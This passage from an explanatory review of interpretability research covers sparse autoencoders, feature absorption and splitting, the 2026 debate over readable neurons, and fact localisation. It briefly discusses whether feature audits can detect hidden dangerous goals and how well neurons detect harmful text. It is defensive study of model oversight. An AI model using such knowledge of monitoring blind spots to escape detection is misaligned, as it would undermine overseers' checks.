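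The dictionary size is therefore not a count of the network's concepts. In a badly tuned autoencoder, 10 to 50 per cent of the features may almost never activate. The learned features also come without names, so researchers name them by looking at the texts that activate them most. The same method made BERT's neuron 221 seem to have one clear meaning, and it can mislead researchers here too.

### Features that split and features with gaps

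A larger sparse autoencoder often changes the features that a smaller one found. If the network had a definite list of features, the larger autoencoder should only add to it. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) cites an early example in which a small autoencoder had one feature for base64, a code that turns data into letters and digits. A larger autoencoder had three features for it, one of which responded to letters and another to digits. Researchers call this feature splitting.

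Splitting is fairly harmless, because a researcher can still recognise the parts. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a less visible problem. Chanin and colleagues asked Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model, for the first letter of various words. In one autoencoder, feature 6510 seemed to detect words beginning with S. It activated on most of them but not on "short", which activated feature 1085 instead.

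The researchers ablated features one at a time while the model processed "short" to find where the information about the letter had gone. Ablating feature 1085, the feature for "short", damaged the model's answer far more than ablating any other. When they removed the part of its direction that pointed towards "begins with S" and ablated the rest, there was no significant effect, which showed that the feature had absorbed the information about the letter.

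The autoencoder can lower its loss by leaving the "begins with S" feature off for the word "short". Suppose that "begins with S" and "short" are perpendicular directions of length 1, and that the word "short" adds both to the activations. If each direction has its own feature, both features have an activation of 1 and the penalty is 2λ. A single feature that points midway between the two directions can reconstruct their sum with an activation of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. Since "short" always begins with S, the autoencoder never needs the "short" direction by itself, and the single feature can replace it.

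Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with four artificial features whose directions they knew. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four perfectly. When the second feature could occur only alongside the first, absorption affected those two but not the others. They also found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds published by others. It was more common in autoencoders with larger dictionaries or fewer active features.

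So the question "which feature represents beginning with S?" has no true direct answer for that autoencoder, if "represents" means being active on every such word. The correct reply is that feature 6510, the obvious candidate, is active on most of these words, and various more specific features are active on the rest.

### Testing whether learned features are basic units

Leask and colleagues tested whether a definite list of features exists. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones).

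They tested completeness by moving features between eight autoencoders for the same layer of GPT-2, an older OpenAI model. The autoencoders' dictionaries ranged from 768 to 98,304 features. If inserting a feature from a larger dictionary into a smaller one improves the reconstruction, the feature must carry information that the smaller dictionary lacked. Many features improved the reconstruction. For example, the dictionary with 1,536 features had one for the phrase "make sure", and the dictionary with 768 had nothing like it.

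One test of whether features are atomic used a second autoencoder, trained on the 49,152 directions of a large dictionary rather than on activations. It had only 2,304 features and rebuilt each direction from about four on average. It split the direction for Albert Einstein into science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that start with a capital E. Given descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the right original feature out of five 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent by chance.

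The penalty can produce such compounds for the same reason that it produces absorption. If three colours and three shapes each have their own feature, there are six features, and a blue square activates two of them. An autoencoder with room for nine features can instead have one for each combination, so that a blue square activates only one.

The evidence that Einstein is a compound is weaker than the evidence that small dictionaries are incomplete. The second autoencoder accounted for only 55 per cent of the variation in the directions. Related concepts also tend to have similar directions, so Einstein's might resemble those for science and Germany even if the network represents him as a single unit. Still, dictionaries of different sizes can contain different features for the same network, so "Which feature represents Einstein?" can have a true direct answer for a large dictionary and a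 false presupposition for a small one that has only the parts.

Even autoencoders of the same size can learn different lists of features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in the random numbers that training starts from. With about 131,000 features each for part of Meta's Llama 3 8B, the autoencoders shared only 30 per cent of their features.

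In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2. The average feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other autoencoders, but most features reappeared in either nearly all of the others or almost none. A feature counted as reappearing if another autoencoder had a direction whose dot product with it was at least 0.7, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

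The features that almost never came back were rarer and often responded to fragments of words. Deleting them did little harm to the reconstruction, even when Gerasimov and colleagues deleted four times as many of them as stable ones. Taken together, though, they filled much the same region of activation space every time, as if two surveyors had measured the same field with their axes at different angles. A question about the region could therefore have a true answer even if a question about one of its features does not.

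### The best evidence for a single list

The idea of a definite list received its strongest support so far in October 2026. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) assume that every activation is exactly a sum of a few directions from a fixed list, with at most K active at once. They also assume that the directions are distinct enough to tell apart and that the features occur in every combination. Under these assumptions, they prove that the list is unique in a strong sense. Any smaller dictionary that still describes every activation exactly must sometimes use at least twice as many features at once.

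Someone who sees a tree beside a pavement every day might invent one word for the pair. The word is efficient until they want to mention a tree standing alone, when they need a second word that means "without the pavement". Separate words for the tree and the pavement would have worked better.

Peng and colleagues also prove that too small a dictionary should find the most common items on the list first, if it keeps a suitable number of features active. This would explain why dictionaries differ. The researchers tested the resulting predictions on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single list of numbers, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. About 70 per cent of the features in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 had matches in all five larger sizes. Autoencoders trained on different kinds of text shared 26 to 59 per cent of their features, whereas a standard statistical method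 that looks for the main directions of variation usually found no directions in common across them.

The third prediction is that a broad feature that splits when the dictionary grows should return when the dictionary grows further, which contradicts the usual account of splitting. This happened in some cases. Broad and narrow features for places, species and the beginnings of words were all easiest to find in the two largest dictionaries.

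These results make it hard to dismiss learned features as arbitrary. They don't show that the list is complete, because the features that match are mainly the common ones, and about 30 per cent of the features in even the smaller dictionaries had no match at every larger size. The uniqueness proof also requires combinations of features that may never occur in language. For example, "short" never occurs without an initial S, which is the situation that produces absorption. Peng and colleagues have a further proof that covers such hierarchies, but no proof can separate features that always occur together. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, concludes for this reason that an autoencoder does not reveal "the" unique set of features.

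### Features in networks that have learned nothing

Even a stable list might describe the text rather than what the network has learned. One way to check is to apply the same method to a network that has learned nothing. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) did this with Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. Heap, Lawson and colleagues replaced the trained weights with random numbers that had the same average and spread, then trained autoencoders on the activations of both versions.

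They then sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. A language model wrote a description of each feature and used it to judge whether the words highlighted in further examples had activated the feature. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, but in the smallest models the random networks scored noticeably worse. Scores were close to chance in a control that gave each word fresh random numbers every time it occurred.

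A random network can do well because it still treats the same word in a similar way each time. A feature that activates only on "bank" is easy to describe and requires no learning. In the trained networks, however, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of words, as one would expect if they tracked something more abstract, while features in the random networks stayed tied to one or a few words.

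Heap and colleagues conclude that high average scores are not enough to show that an autoencoder has found something the network learned. The scores may be high simply because the test is too easy. The researchers don't claim that the features of trained networks are meaningless, and their results would not support that claim.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tests sparse autoencoders on artificial activations, for which the true list of features is known. Korznikov and colleagues generated 3,200 directions in a 100-dimensional space and added about 20 of them together to make each activation. They gave the autoencoders the correct dictionary size and number of active features. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real text, all four types of autoencoder accounted for 71 per cent of the variation in the activations.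 Three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true directions, nearly all common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43 per cent.

On real activations, autoencoders with partly random components scored 0.87 for how well descriptions fitted their features, almost as high as the 0.90 for fully trained ones. But one version only required each direction's dot product with its random starting point to stay at 0.8 or more, so training could still add a perpendicular part of length up to 0.6.

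Nobody can run the artificial test on a real language model, because nobody has the true list of features. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) therefore proposes first checking whether repeated runs agree, since a method that gives different lists each time cannot be reliably finding the true one. Agreement would not prove that a list is correct, because autoencoders could also agree on features that come from the text alone.

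### Concepts that lie along curves

The presupposition that each feature is one direction can be false even when the autoencoder works well. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to start a new line in text of a fixed width. The model has to track the number of characters in the current line, compare it with the usual width, and determine whether the next word will fit.

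Gurnee and colleagues averaged the model's activations for each character count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages lay along a twisting curve. Six dimensions captured 95 per cent of the variation between them. When the researchers replaced the part of the activations in those six dimensions with the average for a different count, the model's prediction about whether to break the line changed. A simple linear formula also predicts the character count from the activations very accurately (R² = 0.985, where 1 is perfect), so researchers who stopped at that result could easily have reported a single direction for character count.

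The curve is a sensible compromise. A separate dimension for each of 150 counts would use a lot of space, while a single straight line would make neighbouring counts hard to distinguish.

An autoencoder found ten features for character count, each active over part of the range. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. The question "Which feature represents a count of 50?" has no single answer, because both do. The count corresponds to a position on a curve, and the relative strengths of the two features show that position. Asking which direction represents character count in general therefore has a false presupposition too.

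Other concepts also form curves or surfaces, as character count does. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found them for days of the week, years, temperatures and colours in Llama 3.1 8B. Moving the activations gradually from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday changed the model's output smoothly, so the shapes affect what the model does. The autoencoders covered each shape with many overlapping fragments. For years, most autoencoders had features for the final digit, each active every ten years, alongside others for the decade.

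This offers another explanation of why seeds disagree, because a curve can be cut into overlapping pieces in many ways, and none has to be more correct than the others. The result is limited in what it shows about other concepts, because Bhalla and colleagues chose concepts that vary continuously or in a cycle. A concept like Paris may be very different from one like temperature. They also say they call these shapes "manifolds" partly by convention and partly in hope, because nobody has shown that real activations meet the strict mathematical definition.

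### The strong feature hypothesis

The search for a complete list rests on what critics call the strong feature hypothesis, which says that a network computes only with directions that each have one meaning. If so, a large enough catalogue of these directions would describe the whole computation. Convincing examples of such directions show that networks represent some things this way, but they are poor evidence for the whole hypothesis because researchers found many of them with a tool that can only produce directions.

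There is also reason to doubt that one correct list exists, whatever any particular experiment shows, because it isn't clear what would count as one meaning. "Dog" might be a simple concept or a combination of all the breeds, and "greyhound" is just as plausible as a simple concept. If the world isn't divided into simple concepts, there is no obvious reason to expect each of a network's directions to represent one.

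A longer list of features doesn't necessarily bring more understanding either. An autoencoder with a separate feature for every activation in its training data would reconstruct each activation perfectly using only one feature at a time, but it would explain nothing.

A list of examples may also be unable to reveal what some parts of a computation mean. A program that repeats an operation ten times has to keep count. The count is not a property of the input or the output, and only somebody who understands the program can say what it is for. If a language model contains anything similar, sorting texts by activation will not identify it.

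The most serious objection is that a system can act on something it doesn't explicitly represent anywhere. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this tacit representation. For example, a chess program may prefer one move after searching through thousands of continuations. The reason for its preference exists only in the search as a whole, not in any one component. A network might likewise pursue a goal through many separate habits, without a feature for the goal. Listing every feature and checking that none is dangerous would then give false reassurance.

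This argument shows only that the strong hypothesis could be false. The hypothesis may also be true but unhelpful, if the directions account for all of the network's computation but most of them mean nothing to people. And its supporters can always defend it by widening the definition of "feature" to include curves, counters and habits. The presupposition that the network has features would then be safe from refutation, but it would have almost no content. Peng and colleagues' version is more useful because its predictions could have failed.

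### Useful without being unique

Learned features can be useful without being the only correct units. Paulo and Belrose suggest treating them as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activation space, and Barez and colleagues advise researchers to present them as one valid approximation among several. This makes it less urgent to settle whether there is a single true decomposition, but it doesn't make every decomposition acceptable.

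In the line-breaking study, for example, Gurnee and colleagues described the same activations in three ways, each best for a different purpose. They first tried to understand the behaviour without learned features and made little progress, because they were looking for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly. They then used learned features to identify which quantities to look for. The curve gave a simpler account of how the model compares the count with the line width, in which parts of the model rotate one curve until it lines up with another. To change the count, they used the six-dimensional space.

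A description can also be useful for one purpose and unreliable for another. Feature 6510 is good evidence that Gemma keeps track of first letters, but it would be a poor detector because it silently misses "short". Chanin and colleagues found that no autoencoder feature matched a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled examples, at detecting first letters. A probe is probably the better choice for someone who already knows what to look for and needs to catch every case.

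The right level of detail also depends on the purpose. A study of spelling needs only one feature for the letter L, while a study of capital letters needs the separate uppercase and lowercase features it splits into. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) argues that researchers should state which concepts they want to explain, and how finely they want to divide them, before they judge a dictionary. It also warns against averaging over all features equally. In hundreds of autoencoders, the features that accounted for most of the activation were harder to interpret and more often duplicated than the rest, so a good average can hide problems in the features that an explanation is most likely to use.

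It is better to ask "which description is good for which purpose, at which level of detail?" than "which feature represents X?" Experiments can check the answers. If a feature is supposed to explain a behaviour, ablating it should weaken the behaviour, activating it should produce the behaviour, and neither should disturb much else. The better question still presupposes that some description is good enough for the purpose, so a researcher should be ready to find that none is. But the description doesn't have to use directions from an autoencoder, and for some purposes a list of neurons might work just as well.

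## Do the findings of 2026 make the single-neuron question answerable again?

Four publications from 2026 argue that researchers gave up on neurons too early. They come from three groups and use different methods. Each rebuts a different part of the case against neurons, but none shows that a model has a single neuron for Paris.

### A circuit of about 100 neurons

Researchers have mostly traced circuits of learned features because they believed circuits of neurons would be too large to be useful. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested that belief on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*.

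Arora and colleagues studied subject-verb agreement. After "The athlete that the managers like", the model should score "does" above "do", even though the nearest noun is plural. They used four sentence patterns, with pairs of sentences in which one noun switches between singular and plural. For each pattern, they selected neurons using 300 pairs and tested the selection on 40 others. Their measure, m, was the score of the right verb form minus the score of the wrong one.

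They tested each circuit by ablating neurons to their average activation:

- Faithfulness = (m with only the circuit intact − m with everything ablated) ÷ (m for the whole model − m with everything ablated).
- Completeness uses the same formula, but with the circuit ablated and everything else intact.

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, confusingly, a completeness of 0, because none of the behaviour should remain without it. Suppose m is 4 for the whole model and 0 with everything ablated. If m is 3.8 for the circuit alone and 0.2 for the model without it, the circuit has a faithfulness of 0.95 and a completeness of 0.05.

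About 100 neurons were enough to control the model's choice of verb, and about 200 brought both measures close to perfect, counting a neuron separately at each position in the sentence. Circuits of autoencoder features were no smaller.

Earlier comparisons favoured autoencoders partly because they treated the entries of a layer's output as neurons. The second set of weights has already mixed the hidden units together by that point, so the output has no privileged basis. BERT's 768 numbers had the same weakness. When Arora and colleagues used the hidden units instead, the circuits became about 100 times smaller.

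A better way of choosing neurons closed the rest of the gap. The usual method moves each activation in steps from its value in one sentence to its value in the other and adds up the effects on m, but its results are noisy in deep models. Arora and colleagues replaced it with RelP, which treats the model's nonlinear functions as linear for a given sentence and needs only one pass. They used this approximation only to choose neurons and ran the final tests on the unaltered model. RelP helped neurons more than it helped some of the autoencoders, so the tie depends somewhat on the method.

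Sparsity describes how many neurons a behaviour needs, and the neurons in a small circuit could still be unreadable. Arora and colleagues have some evidence that the neurons in their circuits are readable. They asked a model for the capital of the state that contains a given city and found small groups of neurons for separate steps, such as getting from the city to the state. Adjusting these neurons could change the answer.

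Given the agreement result, the question "why does the model say 'does' rather than 'do'?" has a true answer if a group of neurons can count as the reason. But the group has about 100 members, and the experiment doesn't show that any one of them makes the difference alone.

### The image-model evidence, read again

The cat-and-car neuron and the car circuit in InceptionV1 persuaded many people that networks mix unrelated concepts. Cammarata, one of the researchers who published them, changed his mind in October 2026. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which he calls an informal essay and a working hypothesis, he argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1. He blames features of its architecture that overloaded the later layers, and weak tools that made those layers look worse than they were.

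Cammarata's main evidence is a retrained network. He and his colleagues had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of the original. He trained a new version of the same size on the same data, with architectural improvements that are now standard, and reports that 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret.

Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Results from the small networks of Elhage and colleagues suggest that superposition should make unrelated concepts share neurons when a network has less room. Cammarata instead found that neurons in smaller networks covered broader concepts, such as cars in general, while larger networks had separate neurons for particular kinds of car.

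This is good evidence that a network of this kind need not have unreadable neurons. It is weaker evidence about the original InceptionV1, which has a different architecture. Cammarata also retrained the original design. Its deep layers were still messy, but when he followed the least readable neurons through training, he found that they spread into neighbouring subjects rather than arbitrary ones. Whether a neuron is "easy to interpret" is a human judgement, and the person judging here had a hypothesis to defend.

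On his new reading, the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share. If so, the neuron has one meaning and was badly described. Olah and colleagues had ruled out a shared shape in 2020 because the pictures they generated showed parts of cats and cars as distinct things. The V-shape reading would have to explain those pictures as well as the photographs.

His argument about the car circuit matters more to the question. One layer has a car neuron, and the next seems to spread cars over several dog neurons. In 2020 the researchers thought this combination stored the car for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron does so, and that he knows of no second published circuit of this shape. If he is right, asking which neuron in the second layer represents cars still has a false presupposition, but it can no longer be corrected by looking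 for a pattern of neurons instead, because the layer doesn't represent cars as such.

Cammarata reports similar results for language models. In a preliminary audit of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90 per cent of neuron poles have one main job and about 7 per cent have two related jobs, while 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative, so a neuron with one job when positive and an unrelated job when negative counts as two successes.

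The figure is far above those of 2023, when an automated project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI rated about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The models, the tools and the standard for saying a neuron has one job have all changed since then, so the difference does not measure progress in any one of them. Cammarata warns that the number depends on how far down a neuron's list of activations one looks. For example, one neuron activates strongly on the Titanic, but also weakly on other voyages and steam engines.

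Cammarata argues that much of what still looks polysemantic is recursive generalization. For example, a neuron that at first detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron would call its meanings unrelated. This explanation could be applied to almost any neuron, since people can find a chain of associations between most pairs of ideas. To test it, researchers can check whether the neuron passed through the intermediate steps earlier in training. Cammarata has done this for some neurons and says the pattern held in all of them.

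### The strongest activations do most of the work

Cammarata and four colleagues followed the essay with a technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), on one language model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The model is a mixture of experts: its layers divide most of their neurons into groups called experts, and a router chooses a few experts for each token (a word or piece of a word). To find out how many neurons in the chosen experts the model needs at once, the researchers kept the 320 strongest of 4,096 activations in each layer for each token and set the other 92.2 per cent to zero. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, rose by 2.9 per cent.

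If the average loss were 2 nats, this rise would bring it to 2.058, and the probability the model gives to the actual next token would typically fall by about 6 per cent. So most weak activations contribute little to ordinary predictions. This helps the case for neurons, because a neuron's response is hardest to describe when its activation is weak.

An average can hide large increases in loss on rare tokens, though. If the ablation destroyed the model's ability to use a concept that matters at one token in 10,000, and raised the loss there by 5, the average would rise by only 0.0005. More than a hundred such concepts could be destroyed without exceeding the 2.9 per cent.

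To find out what the strong activations do, Tigges and colleagues then traced which earlier neurons drive a given neuron and which later ones use its output. They grouped strong activations with the same role into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode, or one mode that accounted for nearly all of their effect. Some had several, including a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes. The researchers say their conclusion is "not that every neuron means one thing", and that some are genuinely polysemantic.

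They also had AI agents write a description of each neuron and tested the descriptions in three ways:

- A second model used the description to judge whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95 per cent of the time when the alternative was random text.
- A model used the description to simulate the neuron token by token where its activations were high. Putting the simulated values in place of the ablated neuron repaired 73 per cent of the damage that could be repaired.
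- Agents used the description to write new text, and made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens had.

The 95 per cent figure is the least impressive of these results. The description "American places" would probably pass a test against random text even for a Colorado neuron, much as the features of random networks scored well in the test by Heap and colleagues. A vague description is less likely to pass the simulation test, because the simulated values replace the neuron's own values inside the model and must have the same effect.

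### From what makes a neuron fire to what it adds

The cat-and-car neuron came from asking what makes a neuron fire. Tigges and colleagues had already moved away from that question by studying how later neurons use an output. A neuron also affects everything after it, and two inputs that look unrelated may require the same effect.

The structure of neurons in recent language models makes this easier to study. Three lists of weights define such a neuron, as *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) sets out. Two of them, g and u, read the list of numbers h that enters the layer. The third, w, is what the neuron writes. The neuron computes

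a = s(g · h) × (u · h)

and adds a × w to the residual stream. The function s returns almost nothing when its total is strongly negative and nearly the whole total when it is strongly positive, so g acts as a gate. The activation a can be positive or negative, but w never changes after training. Whatever the text is about, the neuron can only push the residual stream along one line, in one direction or the other.

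Shone and Dunlap (2026), who worked in a fellowship programme run by Anthropic, took advantage of this in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. Their best example is neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which fires in a text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in a text about who wrote the fourth Gospel. These inputs seem as unrelated as cats and cars, but in both texts the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. An existing automated description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention John.

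The John neuron also shows why the sign of the activation matters. When its gate is open, its activation is always negative, so it adds a negative multiple of w. For example, if the gate's total is 3 and the other total is −2, then s(3) is about 2.86 and the activation is about −5.7. If w has a dot product of −0.4 with the direction for "John", the neuron adds about 2.3 in favour of "John". A researcher who looked only at the words that w favours would get the sign of the neuron's effect wrong.

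Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to read outputs as words. A Jacobian is a table showing how much each number in a later list changes when each number in an earlier list changes slightly. The lens averages such tables over many positions in many texts, which gives a rough translation from a middle layer into the model's vocabulary. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that some positions are noisy enough to corrupt the average.

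With this method, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is strong evidence against the view that a neuron is a bundle of arbitrary meanings, but it has two limits. First, they counted individual cases, so a neuron could still contribute one concept in some contexts and an unrelated one in others, for instance by changing sign. Second, a lens that translates into words is best suited to contributions that have a word. It might miss a running count of characters, like the one Gurnee and colleagues found.

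Shone and Dunlap also tested whether a neuron's output means the same thing in every later layer that reads it. What a neuron writes in layer 10 is still available in layer 25. If every layer used its own code, the new question, "what does this neuron contribute?", would need a different answer for each layer that reads the output. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of them, so the question usually has one answer per neuron.

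The neuron has become readable because the researchers changed what they were asking about it, but the new wording has a drawback. The two texts about John share a word and little else, since one is about a password cracker and the other about an evangelist. If "which neuron represents John the Evangelist?" means a neuron for the man, this one is the wrong answer, because it responds just as readily to the software.

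A neuron's inputs still matter to anyone who wants to use it as a detector. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, call a neuron a "context-gated steering vector", meaning a fixed push that certain contexts switch on. The neurons they chose steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did, but usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. One would expect this if a neuron's output is cleaner than its input, or if several neurons together represent a harmful subject.

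### Larger models need more neurons

The 2.9 per cent result came from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested whether it held across 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion weights. It measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token to limit the rise in its loss to the same 2.9 per cent.

In all four families of dense models, which have no experts, the share of neurons needed per token fell as the models grew. In Google's Gemma 3, it fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed per token was about 20 times as high.

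| Family | Sizes (weights) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The group also found that the 7.8 per cent reported for Goodfire's model is too low, because Tigges and colleagues had left untouched a shared expert that is active for every token. When its neurons are included, their rule keeps about 18 per cent of the active neurons. Ranking all the neurons together reduces the share needed to 12 per cent.

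A neuron in an expert may look selective because the router chooses which tokens reach it. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. The group hasn't run this check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token it is.

The study didn't test whether individual neurons are readable, so its results don't show that they are hard to read. A model could need 286,000 neurons per token, and each could still have a clear function. But the results do make it harder to understand a model by reading its neurons, since a person can't follow 286,000 contributions to a single token.

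The counts of 286,000 neurons in Gemma 3 and about 100 in Arora and colleagues' circuit come from different models, and they also measure different things. Keeping the loss low means preserving the model's preferences among all possible next tokens in every kind of text. The agreement circuit only has to preserve the preference for "does" over "do" in a few sentence patterns. Because this contrast class is so narrow, most neurons make no difference to it.

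### Readable on which texts?

Another reply is that the findings may depend on the dataset, as the meaning of BERT's neuron 221 did. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that people want to understand models largely to foresee unexpected and harmful behaviour, which may arise on unusual inputs. testingthewaters asks which texts Goodfire used and lists kinds that would make a harder test: invented patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt, gibberish, rare tokens known to make models behave strangely, system prompts, and prompts designed to defeat a model's safety training.

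Tigges and colleagues have a partial answer, because their agents wrote new text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in the 10 billion tokens did. This would be unlikely if the descriptions only summarised familiar examples. But text written from a description tests only what the description mentions, so it can't reveal a second mode that appears on prompts nobody thought to write. The Colorado neuron's rare tornado mode shows that such second modes exist.

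Cammarata's essay divided its readers. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, collects several reactions. One researcher called the essay a major moment in the history of science, and another thought it was the most important AI paper of the year. Chris Potts of Stanford University, however, considered it little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it changed the big picture much. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic impression, and said that anyone understands less than 0.01 per cent of how the best models work. Hilton's point is compatible with readable neurons, because someone could describe each neuron well and still not know how thousands of them combine to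 produce an answer.

Goodfire also has a financial stake, because it sells interpretability products. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI discussed an acquisition or partnership with the company, and that OpenAI's chief executive took a particular interest in Cammarata's work during the talks. This stake is a reason to want replication, especially of the 90 per cent figure, which rests on Cammarata's own audit. inneratom-ai plans a labelling study to test it. Goodfire's commercial interest doesn't only favour Cammarata's findings, since the company had earlier built an interface on learned features, which it announced in *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* and had retired by February 2026.

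The results by Arora and colleagues and by Shone and Dunlap came from other organisations, so the case for neurons as a whole does not depend on Goodfire.

### One job per neuron and one neuron per concept

Suppose that the replies all fail and that every neuron in a language model has exactly one job. It is tempting to conclude that every concept then has a neuron, but this doesn't follow. Here is a layer of five neurons in which each has a single job:

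| Neuron | Its one job |
|---|---|
| 1 | adds "Paris" in texts about landmarks |
| 2 | adds "Paris" in texts about governments |
| 3 | marks the text as being about board games |
| 4 | marks the text as being about kings and queens |
| 5 | marks the text as being about metals |

"Which neuron represents metals?" has a true direct answer, neuron 5. "Which neuron represents Paris?" has none if it presupposes that exactly one neuron does, since neurons 1 and 2 both qualify. If the researcher only wants an example, either neuron is a true answer. "Which neuron represents chess?" has no true direct answer on either reading, because only the combination of neurons 3 and 4 distinguishes chess from the other subjects. A text about chess activates both, while one about draughts activates only neuron 3 and one about the Tudors only neuron 4.

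A concept having only one neuron also doesn't imply that the neuron has only one job. The same neuron could be the only one for cats and the only one for cars. Evidence for one claim is therefore not evidence for the other, and nearly all the evidence from 2026 concerns the jobs of neurons.

The number of neurons also limits what clean neurons could show. If five neurons each represent one concept, at most five concepts can have their own neuron. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026), named after neuroscientists' term for a cell that responds to a single concept, points out more generally that a network with more concepts than neurons cannot give independent concepts perpendicular directions. A network that distinguishes more things than it has neurons must use combinations of neurons for some of them. These combinations needn't be arbitrary. Chess shares neuron 3 with draughts because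 both are board games, and related concepts seem to have shared neurons in the same way in Cammarata's smaller image networks, which had less room.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) gives direct evidence that combinations of neurons matter in real models. It examines transcoders, which are networks trained to imitate a layer's computation using only a few active features at a time. Many of the transcoders' features closely matched a single neuron in both direction and activations. The others varied between training runs, which is a reason to be cautious about any one of them, but they included many interpretable concepts that had no corresponding single neuron. Cammarata accepts that the importance of combinations is an open question, and Shone and Dunlap found that facts usually involve many neurons.

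### Which presuppositions have recovered

The question "What does this neuron do?" presupposes that the neuron does something a person can describe briefly. The findings of 2026 largely make this presupposition reasonable again, at least for strong activations in the models and kinds of text that researchers have tried. Researchers can now reasonably expect an answer for most neurons, though a particular neuron may still have several functions or none that anyone can name.

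The question "Which neurons make the model say 'does' rather than 'do'?" presupposes that a manageable set of neurons causes this choice. The agreement circuit supports that presupposition too, for one simple behaviour.

Read strictly, the question "Which neuron represents Paris?" presupposes that exactly one neuron does, and no study of 2026 supports this as a general rule. Read leniently, it presupposes only that at least one does, which is now more plausible. Researchers used to have a general reason to doubt even this, because they took neurons in language models to be mostly arbitrary mixtures. That reason is now much weaker, but a given concept may still have one neuron, several or none, so each has to be checked separately.

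Why-questions that accept only single neurons as reasons have recovered in a more limited sense. If a community rejected them because it believed that neurons were arbitrary mixtures, and it now drops that belief, the questions arise again, but they may still have no true answer. In the network where twenty neurons each add 0.5 to the lead of "Paris" over "Rome", every neuron has one easily described job, but ablating any one of them still leaves "Paris" ahead.

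## Where in a language model is a fact stored?

A language model can complete "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle", so something in the trained network must connect the two names. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, began by asking where a large language model stores its facts. A direct answer would name a place, such as layer 6. Researchers who ask this question, and then use the answer to change what a model says, usually take three things for granted:

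- the fact has one place in the network;
- the place where the network carries information about the fact is also the place where it stores the fact;
- that place is the best one to change in order to get a different answer.

A network carries information in its activations, which last for one run, and stores it in its weights, which remain afterwards. Suppose the weights in layer 5 turn "Space Needle" into a code for Seattle, and layer 10 only translates that code into a form later layers can use. Copying layer 10's activations into another run could then make the model output "Seattle", although the weights that link the two names are in layer 5.

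### Tracing a fact

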